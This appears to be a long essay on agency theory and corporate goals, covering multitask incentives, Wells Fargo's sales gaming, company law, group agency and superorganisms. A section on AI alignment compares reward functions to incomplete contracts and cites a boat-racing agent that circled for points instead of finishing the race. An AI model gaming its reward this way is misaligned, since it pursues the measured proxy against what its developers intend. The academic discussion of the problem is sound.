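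He therefore has a reason to invite an auditor before he sells. If £50,000 of auditing limited his comforts to £100,000, the company would be worth £850,000, and he would be £50,000 better off than without the audit. This is why Jensen and Meckling expected managers to provide accounts and hire independent auditors voluntarily. They thought a bigger problem than comforts was probably that a manager with a small stake may stop looking for new ventures, because learning about them is a lot of trouble.

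In the example, outside shareholders lose nothing because they expected the problem and paid less for their shares. People who have no contract with the company, or who misunderstand the one they have, are not compensated in this way. A company's neighbours may breathe its smoke, and its customers may pay for products they never asked for.

### Jobs that only partly show up in figures

Economists were puzzled that so many employers pay fixed wages, since paying for results might seem to solve the problem. Their usual explanation was that bonuses make pay depend partly on luck, and employees dislike the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave another explanation. Most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one of them changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. If schools pay teachers according to pupils' test scores,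 for instance, teachers may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an adviser in a bank branch has 10 units of effort a day to divide between selling products and serving customers. The bank can count her sales but cannot measure her service, and the value of her work is

value = 2 × √(sales effort × service effort).

| Sales effort | Service effort | Value |
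|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed wage she has no reason to prefer one division of her day to another, so she will split it evenly if the bank asks her to. If the bank adds a bonus for sales, she gains from every unit she moves from service to selling, so she moves all of them and the value of her work drops to 0. A bigger bonus might lead her to put in 14 units instead of 10, but she would put all 14 into selling and the value would still be 0.

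Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this for a builder who remodels a home. If the job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without incentive pay, and that effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on another. Most real advisers would keep helping customers out of habit or decency, so a small bonus should do less damage than it does in the table.

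Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended that employers put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. If one adviser only sells and another only serves, and each produces 10 units, their total of 20 is the same as that of two advisers who each split the day evenly. The bank can then pay the seller a bonus without drawing effort away from service.

Some business practices fit the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and so had strong incentives, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed the difference to ownership. A franchisee gains when his restaurant's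 long-term value rises, so a strong reward for this month's sales is less likely to make him neglect that value than it would a hired manager, who has no such stake. Other explanations could also fit these practices.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

In February 2020 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, pressure to meet unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without customers' consent.

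From 1998, the bank had focused more on sales volume, especially on selling more products to existing customers. The number of products sold was a measurable proxy for what the bank presumably wanted, which was for customers to rely on it for more of their business. Its official goal differed from both. A 2012 company statement said the bank started with what the customer needed, not with what it wanted to sell.

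Between 2002 and 2016 employees forged signatures, created PINs to activate debit cards nobody had requested, and moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts to make them look used. People inside the bank called this "gaming". It went further than the neglect of service in the adviser's example, because these employees were falsifying the sales figures. Some also altered customers' contact details so that colleagues could not reach them for satisfaction surveys, which meant that the pressure to sell corrupted the bank's measure of service as well.

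The top managers of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division responsible, knew about the gaming as early as 2002. One internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. The division brought in more than half of the company's revenue, and its leaders refused to change the sales model. They told senior management and the board that the trouble came from individual misconduct. The board therefore got poor information from the people it relied on to run the division, the kind of agency problem that Jensen and Meckling expected at every level of an organisation.

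Sales growth was clearly an operative goal of the division, since managers measured it, set targets and pressed staff to meet them. Nobody set a target for fake accounts, but according to the Department of Justice, the division's leaders came to regard poor sales quality as a necessary by-product of higher sales and a cost of doing business. One of the prosecutors said that Wells Fargo had put its own interests ahead of its customers'. A contract theorist would ask whose interests these were. The division's leaders wanted the sales, the staff wanted to keep their jobs, and the company eventually paid $3 billion that would otherwise have belonged to its shareholders. The case gives no reason to suppose that the bank had a goal that none of its members held.

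### Whether company law requires profit

People often say that the law requires a company to maximise profit. If it did, every business corporation would have the same goal from the day it was formed, whatever its members or shareholders wanted.

The economist Milton Friedman is the usual authority, but his 1970 article in the *New York Times Magazine* was mainly about ethics. Like Jensen and Meckling, he held that only people can have responsibilities. He regarded an executive as an employee of the shareholders, with a duty to run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He allowed that some people set up corporations for other purposes, such as running a hospital.

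Lawyers who believe in a legal duty to shareholders tend to cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919, before Henry Ford bought out his other shareholders. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and talked of spreading the benefits of industry to workers and customers. The judges held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered a large dividend. But they refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories, because they did not consider themselves business experts.

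The American legal scholar Lynn Stout argued that law teachers had made far too much of the case, because the court did not need its remark about profit to settle what was really a quarrel between a controlling shareholder and a minority. She relied more heavily on the business judgment rule, under which American courts normally leave directors' decisions alone if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. Directors who raise wages can say that contented staff will benefit the company in the long run, and a court will rarely ask for proof. Stout also argued that shareholders own shares in the corporation, not the corporation itself, and that directors are not their agents in the ordinary sense because shareholders cannot simply tell them what to do.

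In 2014 the US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a case over whether a family-owned chain of craft shops could refuse on religious grounds to cover some contraceptives in its health plan. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that making money is a central objective of for-profit corporations, but that modern corporate law does not require them to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". The remark supports Stout but is not decisive, because directors' duties in the United States come mostly from state law.

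State judges have sometimes been stricter. In 2010 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, struck down a defence that the controlling shareholders of the website Craigslist had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The controlling shareholders had said openly that they were not trying to increase the company's value for its shareholders, and the judge held that they could not take that position while running a for-profit corporation. Directors of a Delaware company who have decided to sell it for cash must also seek the best price they can reasonably get.

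Directors therefore have duties to shareholders, and they are unwise to renounce profit in public. But the law leaves them a great deal of freedom in everyday decisions, so the popular claim is wrong about those. If companies pursue profit single-mindedly, the more likely causes are executives' pay, competition and the threat of takeover, which vary from one company to another.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

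Developers of artificial intelligence face a problem much like that of employers who can reward only what they can measure. They call it the problem of alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, its users or society intend. In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

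Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, describe it unambiguously or prove afterwards that it occurred. For example, a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not mention hurricanes. Developers face the same limits when they write a reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that some error in the reward is normal and largely unavoidable.

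Drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argued that a developer may do better to limit a self-driving car's reward for arriving quickly, because making room for other drivers is harder to reward. They also considered the equivalent of selling the firm to the agent, which would mean rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For example, a system that tags photos on a social network might lose reward for bad publicity or for staff who leave. This could penalize some errors that a narrow score leaves out, though the reward would still not reflect harm that didn't affect the company's own results.

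The comparison with an employee fails partly because an employee arrives with his own interests and needs a reason to serve someone else's, whereas a developer gives an AI system its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought this difference was smaller than it looks, because a conflict of interest arises whenever the reward differs from what the developer wants.

The other failure matters more. Suppose a firm pays a mover for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted systems that could predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. Language models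 built since they wrote can readily explain why a mover should avoid a vase, but a system that can state the rule may still give it too little weight. Wells Fargo's employees knew that forgery was wrong, and thousands of them broke the rules under pressure.

### Serving the operator or serving society

Even a system that does exactly what its operator wants can do harm if the operator does not care about the people it affects. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguished direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with society's. In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to avoid bias. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, Mark builds a system to keep people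 using a social network. It succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply, and he leaves it running. The system is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned.

Better engineering may help Ted, but it gives Mark no reason to change his mind. Korinek and Balwit thought Mark's case called for laws, social norms or other outside pressure.

An employer mostly has to accept an employee's goals and work round them with pay and supervision, while a developer tries to put goals into an AI system from the start. Korinek and Balwit saw a deeper similarity, since managers also try to inspire their staff and programmers must also work round the limits of their tools. Their comparison seems weakest on social alignment. An employee of Mark's lives in the society he is polarising, and she may argue with him, resign or talk to a journalist. A system that is only directly aligned would do none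 of these things. An employer who replaces reluctant staff with such a system lowers his agency costs but also loses people who might have stopped him.

Inside a large firm, it can also be hard to say who "the operator" is. Korinek and Balwit noted that different parties may create, run and control a system. At Wells Fargo, software that faithfully served the leaders of the Community Bank might have hidden the gaming from the board. Jensen and Meckling would say that the bank has no goal of its own that the software could serve instead. Korinek and Balwit, by contrast, call a business an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which is the predictive reading.

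### What agency law assumes

Courts had been dealing with disloyal and overambitious agents for centuries before economists wrote about them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applied the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has principles for such questions, including limits on an agent's authority and a duty of loyalty.

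Kolt warned that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. A branch manager who reads ten new account forms a day has a fair chance of noticing a forged signature, but almost no chance if a program opens ten thousand accounts in a morning. The program's record of what it did may also not show why it did it.

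The threat of punishment is even harder to carry over from employees to AI agents. An employee who forges a signature knows he could lose his job, savings and liberty. A program has none of these, so any damages must come from the people or companies behind it, unless the law makes it a legal person with its own property. Kolt called for new technical and legal arrangements to make AI agents' activities visible and to settle liability for the harm they cause.

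## How a group can reach decisions that none of its members would make, from 1979

Companies, unlike programs, own property that a court can take. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can also deserve blame, and much of the argument is about whether a company can intend anything.

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French looked for a company's intentions in its procedures. He said that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart showing who may decide what and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. These rules are usually part of its policies.

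Suppose the haulage company bids for another rival. The acquisitions department proposes a price, the finance director approves it and the board votes for it, all in line with a written policy of growth. On French's account, the company makes this bid for its own reasons, whatever each director's reasons for voting for it. If a director secretly bought the rival's lorries with company money, the purchase would be his act alone. French concluded that companies can be morally responsible and that they are full moral persons with the usual rights and duties. The claim about rights needs a further argument, because something could act for reasons without having any rights.

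Critics objected that the chart often fails to describe how people decide. Two directors may settle a bid over lunch and have the board approve it afterwards. In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected more fundamentally that a person is responsible only for acts that begin in the movements of his own body. A company has no body, so its acts always begin with somebody else. This argument seems hasty, since a man who hires a killer is responsible for the death although somebody else pulls the trigger. Velasquez could answer that the man gave the order with his own voice, but he would then need another reason to deny that a company can give orders through its directors.

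In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) traced a central argument for corporate agency to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium although nobody in it can, but this does not make the crowd an extra being. He also thought that French's side had misunderstood "as-if" intentions. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room warm, and a company might behave as if it wanted to grow, without either intending anything. He therefore did not accept that a company literally has intentions just because attributing them to it helps predict its behavior.

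Garrett (1989) pointed out that the idea that some corporate blame cannot be passed on to individuals, even in principle, is attractive for practical reasons. People angry about a disaster would have a proper target, and the managers' defenders could still insist that each manager was innocent. That attraction can make people less careful about how they argue for the idea. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complained that defenders of corporate moral agency too often relied on poor analogies and "obvious instrumentalism", meaning that they argued for whatever would let people hold companies responsible.

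If the directors also want the haulage company's bid, their intentions explain it well enough, so it is hard to use the bid to test French's account. A better test would be a decision that followed from a company's procedure even though everyone in the company opposed it.

### Three workers and a safety guard

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes such a decision. The employees of a company they own must choose whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The three workers, whose names are added here, judge as follows.

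| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cath | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody has made a mistake in reasoning. Each worker rejects one premise, which is enough to reject the purchase, but each premise has two supporters. The purchase loses by three votes to none if the chair asks for a vote on it directly, but the company buys the guard if she asks for a vote on each premise and draws the conclusion herself.

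The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, two of three judges find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, but only one finds both and would hold him liable. Pettit's example goes further, because nobody favours the result.

The workers could also keep their vote against the guard and overrule the majority on a premise, perhaps by recording that the company considers the danger slight. They must either overrule a majority on some question or let the company hold contradictory views.

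Managers rarely settle three premises and a conclusion in one meeting, but Pettit thought that groups more often meet the same problem across a series of decisions. He imagined a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member's views are consistent, a majority may vote yes, leaving the party with a budget that does not add up.

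A party that kept doing this would become a laughing-stock, and it could hardly pursue any purpose if its decisions undid one another. It could change its earlier decisions, but if it did so every time, people would stop relying on its promises. Pettit concluded that groups with a purpose are under great pressure to let past decisions settle new ones, even when most members would now vote the other way. A company with a signed loan agreement and a published budget is under similar pressure.

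### The impossibility theorem

In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered a group whose members accept or reject several connected claims, and asked whether any procedure could always turn their judgements into equally rational judgements for the group.

They defined rational judgements as complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if the person or group accepts either the claim or its denial for every claim under discussion, and consistent if the person or group never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the person or group also accepts every claim under discussion that follows from the claims they accept.

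They then set three conditions for the procedure itself.

| Condition | What it requires | A procedure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of rational judgements that members might hold | A vote that gives sensible results only when members broadly agree |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another | The chief executive's opinions become the company's |
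| Systematicity | The group's judgement on each claim depends only on members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Members vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion |

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all three conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements. The result holds for any group of two or more people judging at least two separate claims and their combination.

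A case with three people shows why. Setting cost aside, Dev thinks the danger is serious and the guard would work, Eve accepts only that the danger is serious, and Finn accepts only that the guard would work. Three claims then have two supporters each: that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that these are not both true. A procedure that ignores who holds an opinion and treats all claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept that the danger is serious and the guard would work, because it has rejected the claim that these are not both true. But this implies that the danger is serious, which the group has also rejected.

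Groups can get around the theorem, but each method has a drawback. They can give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority. If members vote on *k* connected claims and the group accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of them support it, the group will never contradict itself. Pettit's workers vote on four claims, so each claim would need more than three-quarters of the votes, which means all three workers. The company would then reject the guard unanimously and have no official opinion about the danger, the guard's effectiveness or the cost. That may do no harm in this case, but a large company that needed near-unanimity for everything would get very little done.

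A group with an odd number of members can also get consistent results from majority voting if their opinions allow them to stand in a line so that, on every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group ends up with that person's opinions. Ada, Ben and Cath cannot form such a line because each of them is alone in rejecting one premise, so all three would have to stand at one of its two ends.

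The theorem therefore shows that a conflict is always possible, but not that conflicts are common. If a company's managers mostly divide into the cautious and the bold, they may vote for years without running into one.

### Which condition a firm gives up

Most firms give up anonymity, the condition that every member's judgements count equally. List and Pettit observed that many corporate bodies implicitly authorise their directors to keep the organisation's judgements consistent, whatever the members think, though others can challenge that authority, for example through a shareholder revolt.

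This makes the theorem less useful to anyone looking for a corporate mind. Suppose Cath ran the company and her opinions became its opinions. The company would be consistent and would not buy the guard, but only because its judgements were Cath's. A company run this way cannot disagree with everyone in it, because it always agrees with the person in charge.

A company can do so if it gives up systematicity, as the workers do when they vote on the premises. Larger firms can produce the same effect without voting. Suppose a safety officer certifies that the danger is serious, an engineer certifies that the guard would work, and an accountant certifies that the company can afford it. The safety officer privately thinks the guard is useless, while the engineer and the accountant both think the danger is slight. Each signs only the part of the form that concerns his own job, and the purchasing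 department orders a guard that all three think is a waste of money.

This procedure breaks anonymity too, because the form would look different if the engineer and the safety officer swapped opinions, but nobody has dictated the result. If Simon is right that people make decisions by reasoning from premises that others supply, a large firm probably has many forms like this.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit concluded that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes without matching them issue by issue. Pettit had explained this dependence by imagining a copy of the group. If someone copied every worker's judgements and readiness to follow the procedure, the company's judgements would be the same too, because the group has no separate mental substance that could change them.

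Knowing what the members think about an issue may not tell us what the group thinks about it. In a second hypothetical company, all three workers agree that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but they think the danger is slight, so they too oppose the purchase by three to none. If both companies vote on the premises, the first buys the guard and the second does not, even though their workers have identical opinions about buying it.

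List and Pettit therefore thought that outsiders who considered only individuals had little hope of following what a group agent does, or of arguing with it effectively. That seems doubtful for a company of three. A salesman from a rival firm who wants to stop the purchase should find out that Ada thinks the guard useless and persuade Cath to agree with her. But in a company of 20,000 people, he may never discover whose judgement mattered, so he will probably write to the company rather than to any particular person.

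### How much the divergence proves

The English philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued in the 1970s that a group's opinions are just a summary of its members' opinions. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are. By that test, the workers' company opposes the guard because most of its members do, even though it is ordering one.

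Other philosophers had added that members must know about one another's intentions. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this partly because the other does, and both know all this. But when the person chairing Pettit's meeting announces that the company will give up the pay rise, no worker yet intends the company to do so. They later form intentions to carry out the decision because the company has made it.

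Pettit used this order of events to argue that a group which keeps its judgements consistent is an agent distinct from its members. He also called it a person, since it commits itself publicly and others can fairly criticise it for breaking its commitments. He saw some truth in Gierke's claim that groups are real persons, though his argument did not depend on treating them as living organisms. The group persons he described have no perception, memory or feelings of their own, and they form judgements only on matters connected with their purpose. He called them "crudely robotic".

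Even so, the voting example shows only that a company can reach a judgement and make a decision, and a goal has to last longer than one decision. If the supplier cancelled the order, the company might look for another guard, or the workers might meet again and drop the idea with relief. The theorem doesn't help predict which would happen, because it concerns judgements about a fixed set of claims. Pettit's argument about accumulating commitments is more relevant, since a company that holds itself to past decisions will tend to continue on the same course. Finding out how strongly real companies do this requires observing them.

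In Pettit's account, the company's purpose also comes from its members. All three workers want a safe workplace at a price they can afford, and they disagree only about the facts. The company therefore chooses a means that its members reject, but it pursues an end they share rather than one of its own.

It does not support the idea that companies have feelings, or interests apart from those of the people they affect. If the guard turns out to be useless, the workers have lost their pay rise, and it is hard to see what more the company has lost.

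A sceptic can also say that the whole divergence comes from the voting rules. The same three people, with the same opinions, will buy the guard or refuse it depending on what the chair asks them. If they agreed to vote on the premises, each of them accepted the risk of a result he disliked, as people do when they toss a coin, and nobody thinks the coin has a view. List and Pettit themselves acknowledged that nothing marks some claims as natural premises, so whoever decides which questions come first may decide the answer.

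The workers can also vote dishonestly. Every premise passes by a single vote, so Ada can block the purchase by pretending that she cannot bear the loss of pay. Ben and Cath could each do the same with a premise they accept, and all three have a reason to. If one of them does, the company's supposedly independent judgment will match its members' opinion.

Pettit's defenders can reply that human thought also depends on how its parts are organised. A person can want a cup of tea even though no single brain cell does. A judgement can be real even though a mechanism produced it, so pointing out the mechanism does not by itself refute him.

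This reply leaves open the possibility that groups can be agents, but it doesn't show that any company is one. The sceptic seems right about Ada, Ben and Cath, who can see what their rule has done and change it the same afternoon. The engineer, the accountant and the safety officer may never compare their judgements, so the company could go on buying guards for years. But that would only be a habit unless the company also adjusted its behaviour in order to keep buying them.

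Philosophers have not settled whether groups really exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, returned to the question by comparing List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how humans came to coordinate their intentions.

### Companies and AI systems as agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people who had thought about companies already had a way to think about AI systems. He counted something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and an ability to act on both. For example, a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some will go there. Companies and robots can meet these conditions too, so List suggested that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware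 is people instead of electronics.

He held that corporations literally have goals, and he treated successful prediction as evidence for this. He argued that we have provisional grounds for believing in gravity because we cannot explain what we observe without it. Similarly, if social scientists cannot explain what some organisations do without treating them as agents, we have provisional grounds for believing that they are agents. He noted that economists' models of a profit-maximising firm may fit real firms better than they fit any human being.

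Jensen and Meckling would deny that economists need to treat a firm as an agent, since they explained firms by what individuals gain from their contracts. Economists may treat a firm as a single decision-maker only because it is convenient, as an astronomer calculating an orbit may treat a planet as a point. List's argument requires the stronger claim that economists cannot explain firms without doing so. That may be true of some firms, but it has to be shown case by case, and his examples of firms and states do not show it.

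List then turned to what philosophers call responsibility gaps. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but no court held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thought blaming the company itself could have closed the gap.

He conceded that people may be responsible for what a company does if they carried out the act, authorised it or designed the organisation. Ada, Ben and Cath all agreed to vote on the premises, so if the lost pay rise leaves Cath unable to pay her rent, they share the responsibility, and there may be none left over to assign to the group. The ferry company was much larger, and its failures were spread among people who each did a small part. But some of them had presumably designed its procedures or failed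 to check them, and a court that blames the company may be tempted to stop looking for those people.

Companies are also hard to punish, because a company cannot go to prison and a fine takes money from shareholders who may have known nothing about the offence. *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility* argues that calling companies morally responsible is acceptable only if it does not authorise punishing them as collective entities, and that the debate is then almost pointless. Compensation for victims is easier to justify, because courts can order it without deciding that a company has a guilty mind.

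List expected similar gaps in responsibility with AI. A self-driving car might injure someone even though its designers, owner and regulator had all taken proper care. He did not think that unpredictability alone excuses the people who build or use a system, but they might sometimes bear less responsibility than a human driver would have. He compared designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

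List acknowledged that the comparison between companies and AI systems has a limit. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, and its attitudes depend directly on theirs. People create an AI system and influence what it does, but they are not parts of it, and it may run with little human help. Because the impossibility theorem shows how a group can differ from its members, List had no corresponding theorem for AI. He did not think he needed one, because nobody would expect a fairly autonomous system to simply share its designers' attitudes.

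He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers the liability to somebody else. He also tentatively thought such systems might one day qualify for limited rights and legal personhood. They might gain a stronger moral status if they became conscious, which he regarded as very hypothetical.

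*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, rejects the requirement for moral AI as too onerous, because it is technically difficult and regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible. If it is already fair to make a car manufacturer pay, for example, then whatever makes it fair mostly justifies the liability, rather than the transfer. This objection seems sound, and it doesn't affect List's account of agency, since a system could be an agent in his sense and still be a poor candidate for blame.

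In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez argue that companies and AI agents differ in ways that make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. One obvious difference is that blaming a company can shame or frighten the people inside it into changing its procedures, while a program contains no people who could react this way.

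Some organisations now contain both people and AI programs. The programme for the University of Oxford's July 2025 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI could be blameworthy. Suppose a program takes Ben's place and judges from the accident records that the danger is slight. The company still buys the guard, because List and Pettit's theorem requires only that members' judgements be rational, whether the members are people or programs. But if Cath then cannot pay her rent, only she, Ada and whoever installed the program are left to answer for the procedure.

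## Evidence on whether firms behave like superorganisms

Ada, Ben and Cath each have rent to pay and a life outside work, so their own company's decision can leave them worse off. A company whose members have separate interests can still be a group agent, but it is harder to call it a superorganism. Biologists have worked out the conditions under which natural selection produces superorganisms, and these conditions are the strictest test of the comparison. Other evidence comes from how long companies last, how people behave at work and in groups, and how the size of firms changed with computers.

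### What biologists require

In 1989 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober tried to revive the idea of the superorganism, which most biologists had abandoned. They argued that natural selection can act on groups as well as on individuals, and that a group resembles an organism to the extent that selection acts between groups rather than between individuals within them.

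Suppose one group of ten animals contains eight helpers and another contains two. Every animal has five offspring, plus half an offspring for each helper in its group, but each helper has one fewer as a result of helping. Helpers then have eight offspring each and non-helpers nine in the first group, compared with five and six in the second. The helpers' share falls from 80% to 78% in the first group and from 20% to 17% in the second. Their share across both groups rises from 50% to 53%, because the first group produces 82 young and the second only 58. An equation by the geneticist George Price splits this rise into a gain of about 5 percentage points from the difference between the groups and a loss of about 2 from competition inside them.

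Wilson and Sober's side would see these groups as partly superorganisms. The biologists Gardner and Grafen replied in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) that this view confuses selection between groups with adaptation by groups. They borrowed the idea of a maximising agent from economics. The agent has a set of possible strategies and a measure of how well each serves its objective. For a group of animals, the strategy is whatever the group does or builds. They took the objective to be the group's reproductive success, though they admitted that this choice was largely arbitrary.

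They then looked for six matches between the mathematics of natural selection and the mathematics of such an agent. One is that selection changes nothing when every group is already doing as well as it can. Another is that when all groups fall equally short of their best, at least one rare genetic variant can spread. All six matches hold if the members of each group are clones. Four hold if the members differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success, so that none can get ahead of the others. The other two fail in that case because a better group might need several genetic types together, and rare types may never occur in the same group. None of the six holds if members differ genetically and can also compete.

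No real species meets these conditions perfectly, but Gardner and Grafen thought that some insect colonies come close enough. Honeybee workers police one another's attempts to reproduce, which suppresses nearly all competition inside the hive. Sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a colony to be a superorganism. A clonal group can be one even if every member breeds, and sterile workers may still be in conflict over whether the colony raises more males or females.

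Biologists still disagree about this. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines the six matches and distinguishes two ways of understanding them, with different implications. A 2016 review, *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, describes the claim that group selection produces group adaptation as highly controversial, even though experiments have repeatedly shown that groups respond to selection. Twyman and Gardner (2026) point out that the 2009 model treats all members as interchangeable, whereas Wheeler had applied the word "superorganism" to ant colonies with a queen and workers. They extend the theory to such colonies.

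The main difficulty with treating a firm as a superorganism is competition between its members, rather than specialised roles. This competition makes a firm very different from a group of clones. Two depot managers at the haulage company may want the same promotion, and the one who hides a useful customer list from the other may get it. Either can also take a better job with a rival.

A firm could not fully suppress this competition even by paying everyone an equal share of the profits and abolishing promotion. Workers would still have a reason to slack, as the two loaders did when they split their pay equally, because each would keep all the comfort of his own rest. Gardner and Grafen's model rules this out by assuming that the group equalises its members' reproductive success, which reflects everything they gain or lose.

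The audits and rules that restrain a firm's members do have a parallel in the hive, where bees police one another. Gardner and Grafen argue that a colony becomes a superorganism only once policing is in place, so the colony's own good does not explain why policing evolved. Each bee polices the others because doing so favours her own relatives. Similarly, the owner in Jensen and Meckling's theory invites an auditor because he will get a better price for his shares, which explains his choice without any corporate purpose.

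Firms therefore fail the biological test by a wide margin. The test concerns what natural selection can produce without a designer, but people can deliberately set up a firm to pursue a target, so a firm that fails the test may still have goals. The failure does rule out the argument that firms must have goals because they evolved as ant colonies did.

### What a firm could inherit

Evolution also requires something that passes from one generation to the next. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's routines play the role of genes. These routines are its regular ways of making things, ordering stock, hiring people and deciding what to invest in. They survive changes of staff and differ between firms, and firms with profitable routines tend to expand.

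Suppose two bakeries start with equal workforces. One has a method of planning deliveries that lets its workforce grow by 10% a year, while the other's grows by 5%. After twenty years the first employs 72% of their combined staff, so most of the workers are now at a firm that uses its method, although neither firm has changed how it plans deliveries. The part of Price's equation that concerns differences between groups describes this kind of change, with routines in place of genes.

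Nelson and Winter compared firms with organisms only up to a point. They called their theory Lamarckian, after the French naturalist who believed that animals pass on characteristics acquired during their lives, because firms that are losing money look for new routines and keep the ones that help. Firms can also take routines from their rivals, which animals cannot do with genes. A slower bakery, for example, could hire a faster one's delivery manager or copy its timetable.

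They also saw a routine as a truce between members whose interests conflict. The kettle company's rule about December stock is such a truce, and it lasts partly because neither manager wants to reopen the quarrel. A routine may therefore survive because it prevents conflict, whether or not it makes money.

Routines can also compete inside a firm. If a bank promotes the branch managers who report the highest sales, those who did so by opening accounts that nobody wanted may teach the trick to their new staff. The trick then spreads through the bank even though it harms the bank, just as non-helpers became more common within each group of animals. So routines give firms a form of inheritance, but the routines that spread are not necessarily good for the firm as a whole.

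### How long companies last

*Revising the Superorganism* explains that Wheeler treated an ant colony as an individual partly because a colony persists over time and, once formed, does not dissolve or merge with another. People often go further with corporations and call them immortal.

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, used records of 26,561 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 to measure how long companies last. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped. Their main result was a half-life of about ten years, so half of the companies that enter the stock market in a given year are gone about a decade later.

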